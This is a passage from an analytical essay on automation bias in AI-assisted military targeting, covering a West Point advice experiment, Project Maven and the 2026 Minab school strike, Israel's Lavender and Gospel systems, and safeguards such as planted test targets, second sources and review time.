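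They treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The row probably overstates aversion, because it seems to include trials in which the adviser agreed with participants who were already right and had no reason to switch. The number of trials is almost exactly what one would expect if the table included every easier trial with AI advice.

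A rough correction is possible. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the trials were equally good, about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice began with a wrong answer:

cadets: 258 × 0.23 = 59 wrong first answers, 29 switches, about 50% of useful advice ignored

public: 796 × 0.48 = 382 wrong first answers, 78 switches, about 80% ignored

Time pressure probably made the trials harder than the practice rounds, so the true shares may be higher. Both groups still trusted the machine too little, but the cadets seem to have been better at both using good advice and resisting bad advice.

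The experiment doesn't show that West Point's AI courses caused the difference between the cadets and the public. Within each group, people who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets were also mostly men, took the survey three years later and were preparing for a career in which such decisions matter. The public did little better than chance in practice, which left them little basis for checking the advice.

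The study also covers only one form of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. It could not test whether people miss a target because the system does not flag it, which would be the more likely error when an opponent hides a vehicle from a trained model.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a more reliable system can make human checking less effective.

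### Maven and the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, now combines information from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

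That comparison covers speed and staffing, and figures on accuracy are scarcer. In 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that the corps' analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. One targeting officer told her that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds.

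The Army can easily establish ground truth for the accuracy figures in an exercise with its own tanks, but this is much harder over enemy territory, where the reference answer may be another analyst's opinion. The figures are at least two years old, so they don't describe the current system. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. They also argue that critics should name the system they mean, since a flaw in software that recognizes tanks may not affect software that sorts intelligence reports.

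The United States used Maven extensively in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. These totals are not enough to calculate how long anyone spent on each target, because staff may have prepared many targets long before the war and several people can review targets at once. For example, twenty reviewers working ten hours each would have had 12 minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

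On the first day, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children; other estimates range from about 150 to 175. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

According to those officials, the site had once been a military facility. Years before the war, an American analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a Russian state broadcaster's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose its targets. The people approving the strike did not receive the analyst's information.

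The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's findings, listing outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. The headline is misleading because AI was only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If he is right, there was a human check, but it did not prevent the strike.

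None of these accounts attributes the strike to Iranian deception. The school was not a decoy or a disguised base, and even accurate software would have made the same recommendation if it had relied on the old record. To catch the error, someone had to look at a recent picture or ask the analyst.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used two better-known systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender helps identify people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine could now produce 100 a day. These figures don't show how many of the targets were valid.

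In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

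If that 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. Random sampling is sound, but the reviewers also worked from intelligence files, so if a file linked the wrong person to a militant's phone, they could repeat the system's mistake. The result also depended on how broadly the military defined a member of Hamas. The 10% therefore measures how often Israeli analysts disagreed with the software more than how often the software was wrong.

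The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its software as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

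These accounts conflict on how long reviews took, and outsiders can't tell which is right without records of individual decisions. On responsibility, the accounts agree more than they seem to. If commanders set a low threshold, even a careful reviewer who follows their rules may approve people as targets who are not militants.

Some of Abraham's sources described mistakes involving people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A militant could give away a phone to mislead the trackers, but people also sell and lend phones for ordinary reasons. The data would look the same in either case, so these mistakes are not good evidence of deliberate deception.

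### Fewer errors or faster ones

The strongest argument for such tools is that people also make terrible mistakes without them. Flight 655 was shot down because its altitude was relayed through several people before it reached the captain, and software could have put the correct figure on his screen. A program can compare a target with thousands of records in seconds. At Minab, a simple link between two databases might have raised a warning. Staff who no longer have to gather the information by hand could use the time to check it.

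Whether they do so depends on what commanders ask for. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July 2026 the head of U.S. Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking in November. The number of targets struck was a proxy for success, as the number of trucks had been in Laos.

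A lower error rate can also go together with more errors:

mistaken strikes = number of strikes × error rate

Suppose a force makes 200 strikes with a 4% error rate, so 8 are mistaken. A new system halves the rate to 2% but allows 1,000 strikes, so 20 are mistaken. Supporters could say that the system made each strike safer and critics that it led to more civilian deaths, and both would be right. The comparison would depend on whether the extra 800 strikes were worth making.

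Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, places less weight on who makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up that error. He told O'Connor the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterward. He added that militaries could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, but rarely do.

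Lewis's point settles much of the argument for now. The public figures for Maven, the Gospel and Lavender mostly measure speed, output or agreement with analysts. Without independent checks of a random sample of strikes, even the armed forces can't know whether the tools have reduced the error rate.

### Showing the operator how uncertain the machine is

Crews could make better use of a recommendation if the display showed how reliable it was and why. The Patriot symbol for an anti-radiation missile did not show that the criteria for assigning it were broad. A label such as "Fits a general missile profile, no transponder reply" would have described the evidence more accurately.

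The West Point experiment provides some evidence that information about an adviser's testing affects people's answers. Cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers said the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. Among the young members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. So a label describing a system's testing may help only people who have learned to use it.

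The label also has to be true to help operators. In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets who relied on it more gained nothing. A model's confidence score offers little protection against deliberate deception, because adversarial examples can produce wrong answers with high confidence.

Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that this can happen when explanations are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made people verify the answer themselves worked best.

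### Planting false cases

Supervisors can slip false targets into the stream that operators review and count how many the operators approve. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the scans of ordinary bags. If operators approve 10 of 100 false targets, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Unlike most wartime figures, this rate has reliable ground truth, because the supervisors know which targets are false.

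Planted cases should also keep people alert, if Lyell and Coiera are right that reviewers become careless when a machine is almost always correct. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended something similar for Patriot crews, calling for training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". The crew that shot down the Tornado had practiced recognizing generic threats but had little training in spotting false alarms.

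The method has drawbacks. A planted target takes up time that a reviewer could spend on a real one, and in live operations the software must reliably remove it before anyone fires. The test also measures only the errors its designers think of. Planted decoys would not have revealed that staff approved targets from an outdated database.

### Finding a second source

A second source of information would probably have helped in every case here, and one often existed. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked Flight 655, and its data later confirmed that the airliner had been climbing normally. British investigators thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. At Minab, the second source was an analyst's note.

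More people do not necessarily provide more evidence. Four members of the Vincennes crew believed that the airliner was descending, but they may have been repeating one man's report. Similarly, two analysts who read the same old file are relying on a single source.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could prevent a similar strike if the software searches recent images and records outside the targeting database, but if it uses only that database, it will confirm errors in that database and make them look better supported.

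### Giving people time

The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, while accepting that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation. Commanders could adjust the level of automation to the threat. The case for caution was strong during the invasion of Iraq, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

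The school at Minab could not move or attack anyone, and staff could have checked it weeks before the war. Saving a few minutes on that check had little military value. A sensible rule would require a recent image and a second source for fixed targets, and reserve quick approval for threats that leave no time to check.

More time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence against the recommendation. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on the console for several minutes, and Crist noted that a quick look would have been enough to see it.
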